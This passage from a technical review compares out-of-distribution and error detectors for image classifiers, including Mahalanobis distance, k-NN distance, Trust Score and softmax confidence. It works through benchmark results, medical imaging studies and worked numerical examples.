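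Dropping the low-variance directions would not work in every case. In Ren and colleagues' CIFAR experiment, the useful information was in the highest-variance directions, but for one ViT that Janiak and colleagues examined, the detector did best using mainly low-variance directions.

To choose β for a given model, they compute m|s| at each setting from −2 to 2 and pick the most pronounced turning point. This is usually a maximum, even though lower values of m|s| went with better detection when they compared different models. They note that the two patterns need not agree, but that leaves the rule's results as the main evidence for it.

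Those gains are small. Over twelve models and five collections of unfamiliar images, the average FPR95 was 37.2% for the plain distance, 36.0% with unit length and 35.3% with the chosen β. On a wider set of 21 models, the figures were 40.4%, 37.6% and 37.2%, so most of the gain came from scaling to unit length. Tuning β was more useful where that scaling did harm, as in one ViT where scaling raised the FPR95 from 35.7% to 38.7% and the chosen β brought it back to 35.8%. Tuning can also make detection worse. For a large model called EVA-02, the FPR95 was 37.0% with the plain distance and 40.2% with the chosen β.

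### Training on one narrow domain

Rescaling cannot recover information that the activations no longer contain. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, argue that this loss is common in networks trained on a single kind of image, such as microscope pictures of colon tissue. The features that mark a picture as a tissue slide are the same in every class, so training tends to discard them. The activations for a picture of a street may then fall among those for tissue slides, much as the fox's fell among the cats'.

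The few directions that survive are mostly those that separate the classes. For example, the means of six classes differ along at most five directions. Yang and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, which has 2,048 features, on each of eight narrow datasets. They measured the effective rank of its features, roughly the number of directions that account for most of the variance. On six of the datasets, it was about equal to the number of classes.

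They support the argument with a theorem about k-NN distance. Let ε measure how much familiar and unfamiliar activations differ along the class directions, and let τ² be an upper limit on their average squared length outside those directions. The theorem says that the familiar and unfamiliar scores differ by at most

ε + 4τ²

where the difference is the average amount by which one set of scores would have to move to match the other. If unfamiliar inputs resemble familiar ones along the class directions, and neither group has much length outside them, the two sets of scores are nearly the same.

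The bound as stated is slightly wrong. Suppose every familiar activation sits exactly on its class mean, and every unfamiliar one is 0.1 away from a class mean, at right angles to the class directions. Then ε is 0 and τ² is 0.01, so under the stated bound the scores should differ by at most 0.04. But the k-NN distances are 0 and 0.1. A limit of ε + 2τ holds, because moving an activation cannot change its k-NN distance by more than the distance moved. The scores still converge as ε and τ shrink, but more slowly than the stated bound implies.

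This example also shows that the method can work even when scores are similar. The scores 0 and 0.1 are close, but any threshold between them separates the two groups perfectly. A small gap is a problem only if the familiar scores vary by a comparable amount, which the theorem does not cover.

Mahalanobis distance should in principle detect tiny deviations in low-variance directions, because it divides each squared deviation by the variance in that direction. Yang and colleagues argue that this works less well in practice because engineers often add a small constant to every variance to keep the calculation stable. A squared deviation of 0.0001 in a direction with a variance of 0.000001 would add 100 to the squared distance, but it adds only about 0.01 if the constant is 0.01.

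How much information is lost therefore depends partly on the constant and partly on whether unfamiliar activations really have so little length outside the class directions. In 38 of 40 tests of ordinarily trained networks, unfamiliar activations had more length outside those directions than familiar ones did, which suggests that training had weakened the signal without erasing it.

The experiments are stronger evidence than the theorem. Yang and colleagues report the share of familiar images wrongly rejected when the threshold catches 95% of unfamiliar ones. This is the reverse of the usual FPR95, so their figures are not comparable with those above. When the unfamiliar images came from entirely different domains, the share wrongly rejected averaged 25.6% for Mahalanobis distance on the ResNet-50 and 51.3% for softmax confidence.

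The most direct test of the mechanism uses DINOv2, a general-purpose model trained on a wide variety of images. Mahalanobis distance had an error of 1.1% with the original weights and 22.3% with a DINOv2 model fine-tuned on the narrow datasets.

Yang and colleagues then tried to keep the lost information in the ResNet-50 by giving it a second task during training. It had to use its own activation for each image to predict DINOv2's activation for the same image, minus the directions that separate the classes. The second task reduced the error of Mahalanobis distance from 25.6% to 13.9%. DINOv2 is needed only during training.

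Detecting a new class within the same domain, such as a type of tissue missing from the training set, was much harder. The error was 70.1% for the ordinary ResNet-50 and 59.1% for the one trained using DINOv2. The original DINOv2, which had been almost perfect on images from other domains, did worst, at 81.2%. Its features make it easy to distinguish a tissue slide from a street scene, but not to distinguish one type of tissue from another.

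## What do nearest-neighbour distances add?

A nearest-neighbour detector can flag an input that lies in a gap in the training data, which a Mahalanobis detector may miss because it models each class as a single cloud centred on its mean. In benchmarks from 2025 and 2026, however, k-NN distance usually did worse than Mahalanobis distance computed on activations scaled to unit length.

Suppose a class has 1,000 training activations evenly spaced around a ring of radius 5, and a new activation lands at the centre, which is also the class mean. The new point's Mahalanobis distance is 0, and every training point has a squared distance of 2, so the Mahalanobis detector rates the new point as more typical than any of them. The hull test doesn't help, because the centre is inside the hull. But the nearest training activation is 5 away, while neighbours on the ring are only about 0.03 apart, so a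 k-NN detector would reject the new point.

### Storing the training set

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) applied this idea to trained classifiers in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*. They had found with a statistical test that the activations in each class were not Gaussian, so they wanted a score that did not assume a particular distribution.

The detector runs the training set through the network, divides each last-layer activation by its length and stores the results. It scales a new input's activation the same way and measures the distance to the k-th nearest stored activation. As with Mahalanobis distance, the threshold lets 95% of in-distribution inputs pass.

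Scaling was essential. On an ImageNet network trained to bring images of the same class close together, the FPR95 was 38% with scaling and about 99% without it. Familiar images had longer activations than unfamiliar ones, so the activations of two familiar images could be far apart even when they pointed in similar directions.

Scaling also hides gaps between lengths, though a detector that scales activations can still find gaps between directions. In the ring example, an activation at (0.1, 0) would move to (1, 0), which is on the scaled ring, so it would look familiar.

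### From distance to density

k-NN distance is also an estimate of how densely the training data fill the space around a point. If the k-th neighbour is at distance r, a ball of radius r around the point contains k of the N training activations. Dividing that share by the ball's volume gives the density:

p ≈ k / (N × V × r^d)

Here d is the number of dimensions and V is the volume of a ball of radius 1, which is π in two dimensions. With k = 10, the estimate at the centre of the ring is 10 / (1,000 × π × 25), or about 0.00013. For a point on the ring, the tenth neighbour is about 0.16 away and the estimate is about 0.13, a thousand times higher. A small k makes the estimate noisy, and a large k averages it over a wide area.

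The estimated density always falls as the distance grows, so the detector can rank inputs by distance alone. Sun and colleagues prove that a threshold on distance is equivalent to a threshold on the estimated probability that an input is familiar. Their proof assumes that unfamiliar inputs are spread evenly over the regions where familiar ones are rare, which isn't true of the fox that landed among the cats.

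The density estimate itself is not much use when there are many features. For example, activations with 512 features, scaled to unit length, lie on a surface with 511 dimensions. On that surface, a 1% increase in nearest-neighbour distance lowers the estimated density by a factor of about 160.

### The results of 2022

On a CIFAR-10 network, Sun and colleagues measured an average FPR95 of 29.2% for k-NN distance, 37.9% for Mahalanobis distance and 57.7% for softmax confidence. On an ordinary ImageNet network, the figures were 54.7%, 87.4% and 67.0%.

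On ImageNet, the advantage of k-NN distance over softmax confidence came from one of the four collections of unfamiliar images, photographs of textures, where the FPR95 was 10.9% for k-NN distance and 68.0% for softmax confidence. Across the other three collections, softmax confidence was slightly better, with an average FPR95 of 66.6% against 68.9%.

"Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors" measures the distance to the kth nearest stored training example. It tests values of k from 1 to 5,000 and settles on 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet. When only a random 1% of the ImageNet training set was stored, the best k fell to 10. The density formula predicts this, because k and the number of stored examples, N, both shrink by a factor of 100.

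Storing the activations of all of ImageNet's roughly 1.3 million training images takes about 10.5 gigabytes, at 2,048 features per image and four bytes per number. The class means and covariance matrix for a Mahalanobis detector take about 25 megabytes. But the 1% sample takes only about 0.1 gigabytes, and its FPR95 was no worse, at 54.3%. Processing an image took 10.3 milliseconds with the full set and 7.0 milliseconds with either the sample or softmax confidence.

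### Rankings since then

*COMBOOD* (2026) notes that k-NN distance came first in an evaluation by OpenOOD, a widely used benchmark, among detectors that work without retraining the network. It no longer leads in more recent comparisons. Müller and Hein tested it alongside the Mahalanobis scores, with these average FPR95 figures:

| Score | 44 ImageNet models | 8 CIFAR-100 networks |
|---|---|---|
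| Softmax confidence | 52.7% | 62.1% |
| k-NN | 48.9% | 50.9% |
| Mahalanobis | 42.5% | 52.5% |
| Mahalanobis, unit length | 34.9% | 44.1% |

De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on 42 ImageNet models in *Representation Trajectories Matters*. k-NN distance had a lower FPR95 than softmax confidence on 21 of the models, and Mahalanobis distance with unit-length scaling beat k-NN distance on 37. The researchers stored only 50 images per class, which may have worsened k-NN distance's results, although about ten per class had been enough for Sun and colleagues.

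The type of network made a large difference. k-NN distance beat softmax confidence on 14 of the 17 convolutional networks but on only 3 of the 14 standard vision transformers trained with labels. In *Far Away in the Deep Space*, Galesso, Argus and Brox (2022) found a different pattern when they searched driving scenes for unexpected objects, such as animals on the road. They compared the activation for each small patch of a scene with 100,000 stored activations. k-NN distance beat a score based on the logits by a wide margin with a vision transformer, but lost to it with a ResNet-50. They took the transformer's activations from inside its attention layers, where k-NN distance worked much better than on the layers' outputs. The choice of activations may therefore matter more than the type of network.

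k-NN distance can still be useful as part of a combined score. *COMBOOD* adds it to a form of Mahalanobis distance, and the combination beat k-NN distance alone in most tests.

### Neighbours in high dimension

With enough independent features, an activation's nearest neighbour is almost as far away as its furthest. Suppose 50,000 training activations and one new activation come from the same Gaussian, with a variance of 1 in every feature. With two features, the nearest training activation is typically about 0.01 away and the furthest is more than 5 away. With 1,000 features, the nearest is about 41 away and the furthest is about 48 away.

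Real activations are less extreme because their features are correlated. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, proved that when data lie on or near a low-dimensional surface, the accuracy of a k-NN method for finding a class's dense regions depends on the dimension of the surface, not on the number of features. Galesso and colleagues found that the distances in their driving scenes had not collapsed to a single value. Even so, detection with a convolutional network improved when they retrained it with fewer features, while the transformer did best with its usual 384. Ghosal, Sun and Li (2023), in *How to Overcome Curse-of-Dimensionality for Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, trained networks to rely on the most relevant features for each class decision, and reported an FPR95 on CIFAR-100 about 16% lower than the best earlier distance method's.

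Some training points, known as hubs, also become neighbours of a great many inputs. In the 1,000-feature example, a training activation is among the ten nearest neighbours of one new input in 5,000 on average. The activation closest to the centre of the cloud is among the ten nearest for roughly one in 20, because a central point is a little closer than average to everything. If a hub is an odd or mislabelled image, it distorts the scores of many inputs. Scaling activations to unit length removes the hubs in this example, but hubs can form around the average direction when activations mostly point in similar directions.

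The detector may also reject ordinary examples of rare classes. If a class has 40 training images and k is 50, the 50th neighbour of even its most typical member must come from another class. A smaller k helps only partly, because distances are still larger in classes with fewer images. If two classes are equally spread out in eight dimensions and one has a hundredth as many images, k-NN distances within the smaller class are about 1.8 times as large. The ImageNet setting of k = 1,000 reaches across most of a class, since each class has about that many images, and would work badly on a less balanced dataset.

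### Using the neighbours' labels

k-NN distance ignores which class the network chose. Errors tended to be further from the training data in Bonnasse-Gahot's networks, but an input can be far away for reasons that make it no harder to classify.

Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, found that the detector of Sun and colleagues can flag many images that a network classifies correctly. They trained networks to recognise ten kinds of target in simulated radar images with heavy added noise, then applied the detector with a threshold meant to accept 99% of such images. In the four networks they examined closely, it flagged 48% to 92% of simulated images without the noise, although the networks classified 91% to 99% of the clean images correctly. The distance was more informative on real radar images, where each network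 was less accurate on the flagged images (52% to 78%) than on the rest (76% to 92%).

The Trust Score, which Jiang and colleagues proposed, compares two distances:

Trust Score = distance to the nearest other class / distance to the predicted class

A score below 1 means another class is closer than the predicted one. Before measuring distances, the method can discard the most isolated examples in each class, so that stray or mislabelled examples have less influence.

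In the earlier example of cats and dogs plotted on a plane, P is almost on the boundary. It is about 1.3 from the nearest cat and 1.7 from the nearest dog, so its Trust Score is 1.3. Q and R, which are far from the training data, both score about 2.3. If Q moved further out, its score would fall towards 1 as the two distances became nearly equal, while its softmax confidence would keep rising. S, the fox, gets a very high score because it is surrounded by cats and far from any dog.

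Jiang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the data, a high score means the network probably agrees with the best possible classifier. Even that classifier makes mistakes on ambiguous inputs, so the network can agree with it and still be wrong.

On five small datasets with few features, the Trust Score separated right answers from wrong ones better than the classifiers' own confidence did. The advantage shrank as a digit classifier was trained to higher accuracy. On larger image datasets the score offered little or no improvement, and the Trust Score paper describes its CIFAR-100 result as essentially negative. Reducing the activations to 20 dimensions made little difference, so the number of features was probably not the only obstacle. Another possible cause is that a trained network often places a misclassified image among examples of the wrong class, so its nearest neighbours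 match the wrong prediction. *Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (2022) combines each class's nearest-neighbour similarities with the classifier's own output.

*Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) looks for disagreement in earlier layers too. At every layer, the method finds the 75 training examples whose activations point in the most similar directions. For each possible label, it counts how many of these neighbours have a different label. It makes the same count for several hundred held-out examples, using their correct labels. A label's credibility is the share of held-out examples whose count is at least as high as the label's, and the method predicts the most credible label.

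For example, if a network's four layers give 300 neighbours in total and 30 of them are not cats, the credibility of "cat" is the share of held-out examples that had at least 30 mismatched neighbours. If 150 of 750 did, the credibility is 20%.

Accuracy barely changed, going from 99.2% to 99.1% on MNIST, from 90.6% to 90.9% on house numbers and from 93.4% to 93.6% on traffic signs. On distorted images and images of unknown classes, credibility was below 10%, while the ordinary networks' confidence was between 20% and 50%. But credibility is a rank among familiar examples, not a probability of being right. Rejecting every input with credibility below 10% could also reject up to about a tenth of ordinary inputs, many of them correctly classified.

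More recent evidence supports looking at earlier layers, at least for detecting unfamiliar inputs. De la Jara and colleagues trained a small network on familiar images to predict each layer's activation from the one before, then measured its error on new images. Adding this measure to k-NN distance lowered the FPR95 in 127 of 152 comparisons, by an average of 8.8 percentage points. The measure may help because two images can be close together in the last hidden layer even if their activations differed in earlier layers.

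## Does detecting unfamiliar inputs amount to detecting errors?

A network can classify an unfamiliar input correctly and misclassify a familiar one, so detecting unfamiliar inputs does not amount to detecting errors. In tests, softmax confidence usually detects errors better than Mahalanobis distance or k-NN distance. The main exceptions are some inputs from new classes.

Detecting unfamiliar inputs and detecting errors are easy to confuse because the same scores are used for both. An out-of-distribution benchmark mixes a network's ordinary test images with images from elsewhere. A detector does well if it separates the two groups, whether or not the network labelled the images correctly. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) explains that such detectors are used because networks tend to do well on data like their training data and worse on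 other data. That is true on average, but there can be many exceptions.

### How a perfect detector can miss most errors

Suppose a network receives 9,000 familiar photographs and 1,000 that show scenes in fog, which the training set did not include. The network mislabels 8% of the familiar photographs and 30% of the foggy ones.

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, so accepted | 8,280 | 720 | 9,000 |
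| Foggy, so rejected | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

A perfect OOD detector rejects every foggy photograph and nothing else, so its AUROC for detecting fog is 1. But it catches only 300 of the 1,020 errors (29%), and the network's answers are right for 70% of the rejected photographs. Its AUROC for detecting errors is 0.61. By comparison, rejecting the least confident tenth of the CIFAR-10 test images in Gogulapati's experiment would catch 60% of that network's errors.

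Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) ran this kind of test on real networks in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. They used the known source of each image to simulate a perfect OOD detector for 54 combinations of a network and a set of unfamiliar images. When the unfamiliar images came from new classes, every rejection was justified, because the network could not have classified them correctly. But the median share of errors caught was below 93%, because the detector accepted every familiar image, including those the network misclassified. The share was even lower for distorted images and adversarial examples.

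These percentages depend on how many unfamiliar images the test contains. A network with 93.7% accuracy makes 630 errors on 10,000 familiar images. If the test adds 10,000 images from new classes, a perfect OOD detector catches 94% of all errors. If it adds only 1,000, the detector catches 61%. In ordinary use, where most inputs are probably familiar, a perfect OOD detector could therefore miss a larger share of errors than in a benchmark.

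The line between familiar and unfamiliar inputs can also be unclear. Guérin and colleagues brightened CIFAR-10 test images by factors of 2, 3 and 4, and a ResNet-34's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%. Any rule for when a brightened image becomes OOD is arbitrary, but each of the network's answers is either right or wrong. They therefore recommend scoring detectors on how well they detect the network's errors, which is easy when the test images have labels. When they compared six detectors on OOD detection and on error detection, the rankings differed.

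This approach also changes how engineers should build a detector. One of the six detectors draws a box around the training activations of each class and rejects any input whose activations fall outside it. Engineers usually include every training example, even those the network gets wrong, which can make the boxes much larger. Leaving out the misclassified examples raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no change in the share of rejections that were justified.

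### Scoring detectors on errors

Jaeger and colleagues built a benchmark called FD-Shifts to compare scores that different research fields had tested separately. It covers six image collections, including CIFAR-100, house numbers, tissue slides and photographs from wildlife cameras. For each, they trained networks and measured AURC on ordinary test images and several kinds of shifted images.

Some of the shifts keep the labels valid. Corrupted images have one of 15 kinds of damage, such as noise or blur, at one of five strengths. Unseen subclasses are new varieties of a known class. For CIFAR-100, Jaeger and colleagues grouped the classes into broader ones and left one member of each group out of training. A network might learn "large carnivore" from bears, leopards, lions and tigers, and then have to classify wolves.

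Other tests add images from new classes, for which every answer is wrong. In these tests, Jaeger and colleagues removed the network's errors on familiar images, so the score measured only how well each method distinguished images from new classes from familiar images the network classified correctly. The table gives AURC, multiplied by 1,000, for a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100, and lower values are better.

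| Test images | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test images | 14.2 | 21.4 |
| Unseen subclasses | 70 | 158 |
| Corrupted images | 69 | 83 |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 238 | 219 |
| New classes from Tiny ImageNet | 255 | 222 |
| House numbers | 456 | 470 |

Softmax confidence beat Mahalanobis distance on all 12 tests with ordinary images, unseen subclasses or corrupted images, across all six collections. Mahalanobis distance won at least 7 of the 11 tests with new classes. Among the exceptions, softmax confidence was much better on new species in the wildlife photographs (267 against 360, where lower is better) and slightly better on house numbers. House numbers look nothing like CIFAR-100 photographs, so a large difference in appearance was not enough for Mahalanobis distance to win.

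The new-class figures are high partly because every added image is an error. If the first new-class test contains CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images and the roughly 9,200 CIFAR-100 test images that the network labels correctly, even a perfect ranking would score about 170. Mahalanobis distance, at 219, would then be about 50 above the minimum and softmax confidence, at 238, about 70 above it, which is a larger proportional difference than that between 219 and 238.

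Unseen subclasses show most clearly why distance can mislead. In the earlier plot of cats and dogs, the network confidently labels the point R "cat", but a detector based on distance would reject it. If R is an unfamiliar breed of cat, the label is correct, and a detector based on softmax confidence would accept it.

One might suspect that the result comes from AURC's heavy penalty for confident errors. Traub and colleagues show that their alternative, AUGRC, depends only on AUROC, measured on errors, and the network's accuracy, a:

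AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × a × (1 − a) + ½(1 − a)²

For a given network and test set, a is fixed, so AUGRC and AUROC rank detectors in the same order. Later comparisons using these two metrics have also favoured softmax confidence, so the choice of AURC is unlikely to explain the result.

Some earlier comparisons may have underrated softmax confidence. Computers usually store numbers with 32 bits, which is too few to distinguish a confidence of 0.99999999 from 1. Very confident answers then get the same score even though their logits differ. Jaeger and colleagues found that, for a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, 32-bit storage lowered the AUROC for detecting errors from 0.949 to 0.859. They used 64 bits in their own benchmark.

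### Medical images

Errors on familiar inputs matter particularly in medicine, where a hospital may use a network mostly on the kind of scan it was built for. Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, tested nine confidence scores on six datasets, including chest X-rays, breast ultrasound scans and photographs of the retina. None of the other scores consistently beat softmax confidence. The result held when they repeated most of the comparison with two other types of network.

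Some of the scores had done well at OOD detection, including DUQ, which measures distance to the centre of each class. Bernhardt and colleagues also tested the Trust Score, which did well on some datasets but poorly on kidney cells and chest X-rays, where the classes overlapped more in feature space. They did not test Mahalanobis or k-NN distance. They stress that softmax confidence was far from adequate. At a threshold that wrongly rejected 20% of correct answers, it still missed a large share of the errors on most datasets.

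Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024), in *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, compared the two tasks on the same images. They trained networks on photographs of skin lesions without rulers and on ultrasound scans without written annotations, then tested the networks on images that did have rulers or annotations. The table shows the average AUROC over the two datasets and two types of network.

| Score | Detecting rulers and annotations | Detecting errors |
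|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.75 | 0.56 |

Mahalanobis distance was much better than softmax confidence at finding the unfamiliar images, but worse at finding the errors. Neither was a strong error detector. Anthony and Kamnitsas measured Mahalanobis distance in an early layer, where rulers are easiest to detect, but they report that it was also poor at finding errors when measured in other layers.

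They also found that the network can get an unfamiliar input right for a bad reason. When they covered the ruler or annotation in each of the 478 images with pixels from the same image and ran the network again, some correct diagnoses became wrong. The network had been right in those cases only because of the ruler or annotation, and a similar mark on another patient's image could just as easily mislead it. A test that counts only errors treats such answers as successes. An engineer may reasonably want to reject them, even if that means also rejecting some answers that are right for good reasons.

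### Results from 2026

In the most detailed recent comparison, Shin and Kim tested 20 scores on altered and unusually difficult versions of ImageNet. Every image belonged to a class the network could predict, so the scores only had to separate right answers from wrong ones. The table shows the average AUROC for some of the scores on three networks.

| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
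|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.854 | 0.853 | 0.832 |
| Trust Score | 0.826 | 0.836 | 0.807 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.504 | 0.822 | 0.802 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.423 | 0.807 | 0.776 |
| Mahalanobis, unit length | 0.456 | 0.802 | 0.786 |
| k-NN | 0.494 | 0.525 | 0.684 |

Softmax confidence came first on all three. On ViT-B/16, Mahalanobis distance did worse than guessing, so wrong answers tended to have more typical activations than right ones. Scaling activations to unit length greatly improved OOD detection in Müller and Hein's tests, but here it changed the AUROC by at most about 0.03. Softmax confidence also had the best AUGRC on ViT-B/16. Multiplied by 1,000, with lower values better, the scores were 98 for softmax confidence, 174 for k-NN distance and 189 for Mahalanobis distance.

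The table reports a new test of three fairly old network designs, dating from 2019 to 2022. Shin and Kim also tested DINOv2, a more recent model that learned its features without labels. On that model, softmax confidence had an AUROC of 0.852, and the best other score had 0.855. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reviews earlier evaluations and likewise concludes that elaborate scores rarely beat simple ones based on the logits.

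Distance can detect errors well when it is measured on features that depend on the network's answer. *Foundation Model and Radiomics Distance Scores for Post-Hoc Segmentation Failure Detection* (2026) studied networks that outline organs in medical scans. It used DINOv3, a separate general-purpose image model, to compute a Mahalanobis distance for each scan. Distances based on features of the whole image were better at identifying hospitals where the network did badly than at finding the bad outlines within one hospital. Distances based on features of the region the network had outlined also found individual failures within a hospital.

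The Trust Score fits this explanation. It is the only distance in the table above that takes into account the class the network predicted, and it was the best of those distances on all three networks. Plain Mahalanobis distance uses the nearest class mean regardless of the prediction, so an activation typical of dogs gets a good score even when the network classifies the input as a cat.

### Are detectors measuring the right thing?

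The studies discussed so far accept that detectors can find unfamiliar inputs but object that this is the wrong goal. Li and colleagues argue that detectors built from an ordinary classifier are unreliable even at finding unfamiliar inputs. Distance scores measure whether an activation is unusual, and softmax confidence measures how strongly the network favors one class over the others, but neither is the probability that an input came from a different distribution.

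Distance can fail to detect unfamiliar inputs. A ResNet-18 trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks learned to tell these apart with 95% accuracy, but its training didn't require it to learn what separates cats from dogs. Its activations for pictures of dogs almost completely overlapped with those for cats, so Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs barely better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.537. Confidence can fail in the same way. A small network trained on cars and trucks confidently classified many dogs as trucks.

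Even when the activations do differ, a perfect description of the familiar data is not enough. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an input x is OOD depends on the ratio

p(x | OOD) / p(x | familiar)

and a detector fitted to familiar data estimates only the bottom of this fraction. Li and colleagues illustrate the problem with one-dimensional data in which familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and OOD inputs follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The points 2 and −2 are equally far from the familiar mean and have the same familiar density, so Mahalanobis distance gives them the same score. But the ratio is 7.4 at 2 and 0.0025 at −2. If the two kinds of input are equally common, the first point has an 88% chance of being OOD and the second only 0.2%. Nothing in the familiar data reveals which side the OOD inputs will be on.

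Li and colleagues found a related problem in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The Gaussian model behind Mahalanobis distance fits the familiar activations best when it uses their actual covariance. As the researchers gradually replaced this covariance with one that treats every direction alike, the fit worsened, but detection of new classes steadily improved.

### How much the features could reveal

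Li and colleagues next estimated how much of the failure comes from the features and how much from the way a score uses them. For each of four ImageNet networks, they trained a linear classifier on the activations to distinguish familiar images from OOD ones, which a real detector would not have. They treat the classifier's remaining error as irreducible, meaning that no score based on the features could avoid it.

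That is a useful estimate but not a strict limit. If OOD activations lie at the centre of a ring of familiar ones, as in the earlier example, a linear classifier has an AUROC of about 0.5, yet k-NN distance separates the two groups perfectly. Real feature spaces have hundreds of dimensions, which give a linear classifier many more ways to separate the groups, so the error in the estimate may be small, though a curved boundary could still do better.

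They also used the OOD images to choose which directions Mahalanobis distance should measure. Keeping only the most useful directions raised its AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the vision transformers, this closed nearly all of the gap between Mahalanobis distance and the linear classifier. The activations in those networks usually did contain the necessary information, but the distance also included irrelevant variation that obscured it.

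An engineer cannot choose the best directions in advance, because they depend on the OOD images. For one vision transformer, Li and colleagues chose the 32 directions that best detected ImageNet-OOD, which contains photographs from classes outside ImageNet's thousand. Detection improved on those photographs but got worse on close-up textures and on photographs of plants and animals. Relative Mahalanobis distance is designed to discount irrelevant directions using only familiar data, but for vision transformers it performed about as well as the plain distance or worse.

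### When a failed OOD detector is a good error detector

Some of the OOD detection failures that Li and colleagues report would be useful for catching errors. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects but have only one official label. Softmax confidence tends to be low on these images, so a detector that relies on it separates them poorly from images of new classes, with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Flagging these familiar images is a mistake in OOD detection, but it is sensible in error detection because the network may well choose an object other than the labeled one.

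The same is true of one of their tests on text, which used BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The OOD examples came from SNLI, a dataset of sentences based on image captions. Softmax confidence accepted 95.6% of them at the usual threshold. But SNLI uses the same three labels as BART's training data, so many of the accepted answers may have been correct, even though FPR95 counts them all as failures.

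Labeling a dog as a cat is an error under both definitions, but measuring the activation's distance or the network's confidence does little to reveal it. This is the part of Li and colleagues' argument that matters most for catching errors.

Training a network to detect OOD inputs can also create errors. In a method called outlier exposure, engineers add unrelated images during training and teach the network to be unsure about them. When Li and colleagues did this with a CIFAR-10 network, it became better at detecting most kinds of new classes, but its accuracy on shifted images of familiar classes fell by more than 10%.

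Adding an "anything else" class has a different weakness, which is that it can miss unfamiliar inputs that resemble a known class. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. It correctly assigned bottles and cans to the extra class, since they resemble cups, but it did badly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

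### Do benchmarks and larger models answer the objection?

OOD detection methods catch many unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues' results support this, especially for larger models trained on more varied data. The table shows the FPR95 of softmax confidence for a standard ResNet-50 and the largest version of DINOv2.

| OOD images | ResNet-50 | DINOv2 ViT-G/14 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-OOD | 77.4% | 56.2% |
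| Textures | 66.2% | 48.0% |
| Plants and animals | 70.3% | 44.8% |

Other scores benefit from better features too. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports an FPR95 of 17.2% for k-NN distance with DINOv2 on one set of closely related classes, compared with 29.9% for a method based on CLIP.

Poor results on a benchmark may also reflect a flaw in the benchmark. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found that one widely used test included a class from the training data among its OOD images. A good detector should accept that class, but the test counted this as an error. Correcting the test raised an AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. The paper presents this as complementary to Li and colleagues' argument, since even after engineers fix a faulty benchmark, they cannot know in advance what unfamiliar inputs will look like.

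Larger models reduce the problem that Li and colleagues describe but do not eliminate it. With the largest DINOv2 model, their linear classifier still had an error of more than 5% on ImageNet-OOD, and the best of six ordinary detectors did worse. Using the OOD images to choose directions again recovered much of the difference. So the larger model had learned more of the relevant features, but the detectors still lacked a way to select them.

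Part of the improvement from pretraining may come from the models having already seen similar images. Li and colleagues compared 54 models and found that those pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection with many more classes, had a much higher AUROC on ImageNet-OOD. ImageNet-OOD takes its photographs from that same collection, so they were not really new to these models. An engineer can benefit by pretraining on as many kinds of input as possible, but the result does not show how well a detector would handle inputs missing from the pretraining data.

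### Combining confidence and distance

If confidence and distance fail on different inputs, using both should help. Li and colleagues tested the simplest combination, which puts softmax confidence and Mahalanobis distance on the same scale and adds them. It improved texture detection for many models, but had no clear advantage on ImageNet-OOD or on plants and animals. ViM, a more elaborate combination, was also inconsistent. Neither method can distinguish dogs from cats when their activations are the same.

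Adding a feature distance to a score based on softmax confidence can make error detection worse. In Gogulapati's network, it lowered the AUROC from 0.923 to 0.881 and raised the AURC by about 59%. The distance contained some information about errors, but it also moved many correct answers down the ranking.

Shin and Kim explain why the gains are usually small. Training pushes the network to arrange its activations so that the output layer can separate the classes. Distance in feature space therefore mostly measures how clearly an activation belongs to its class, which softmax confidence already measures. In their experiments on ViT-B/16, measuring distance to the predicted class instead of to all the training data raised AUROC by 5.6 percentage points when they used distance alone, but by only about 0.2 points when they combined it with softmax confidence.

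Their own detector, CANARY, looks for what softmax confidence leaves out. It discards the 512 directions in which the training activations vary most, which on ViT-B/16 leaves 256. In the remaining directions, it measures the k-NN distance to correctly classified training examples of the predicted class. It then converts this distance and softmax confidence into ranks between 0 and 1, where a low rank means that few correctly classified images look as suspicious. The final score is

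w × ln(confidence rank) + (1 − w) × ln(distance rank)

The weight w, tuned on ordinary labelled images, came out between 0.70 and 0.95, so confidence counts for most of the score. Suppose w is 0.9, image A has a confidence rank of 0.5 and a distance rank of 0.01, and image B has ranks of 0.4 and 0.5. Confidence alone makes A look safer, but the combined scores are −1.08 for A and −0.89 for B, so the detector would reject A first.

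Compared with softmax confidence, CANARY raised the average AUROC from 0.854 to 0.855 on ViT-B/16, from 0.853 to 0.858 on ConvNeXt-B and from 0.832 to 0.841 on EfficientNet-B4. Across five networks, its AUROC matched or beat that of softmax confidence in 379 of 385 tests and was at most 0.0002 lower in the other six. The improvements were reliable but small, and they were largest for the networks whose softmax confidence was worst at predicting errors.

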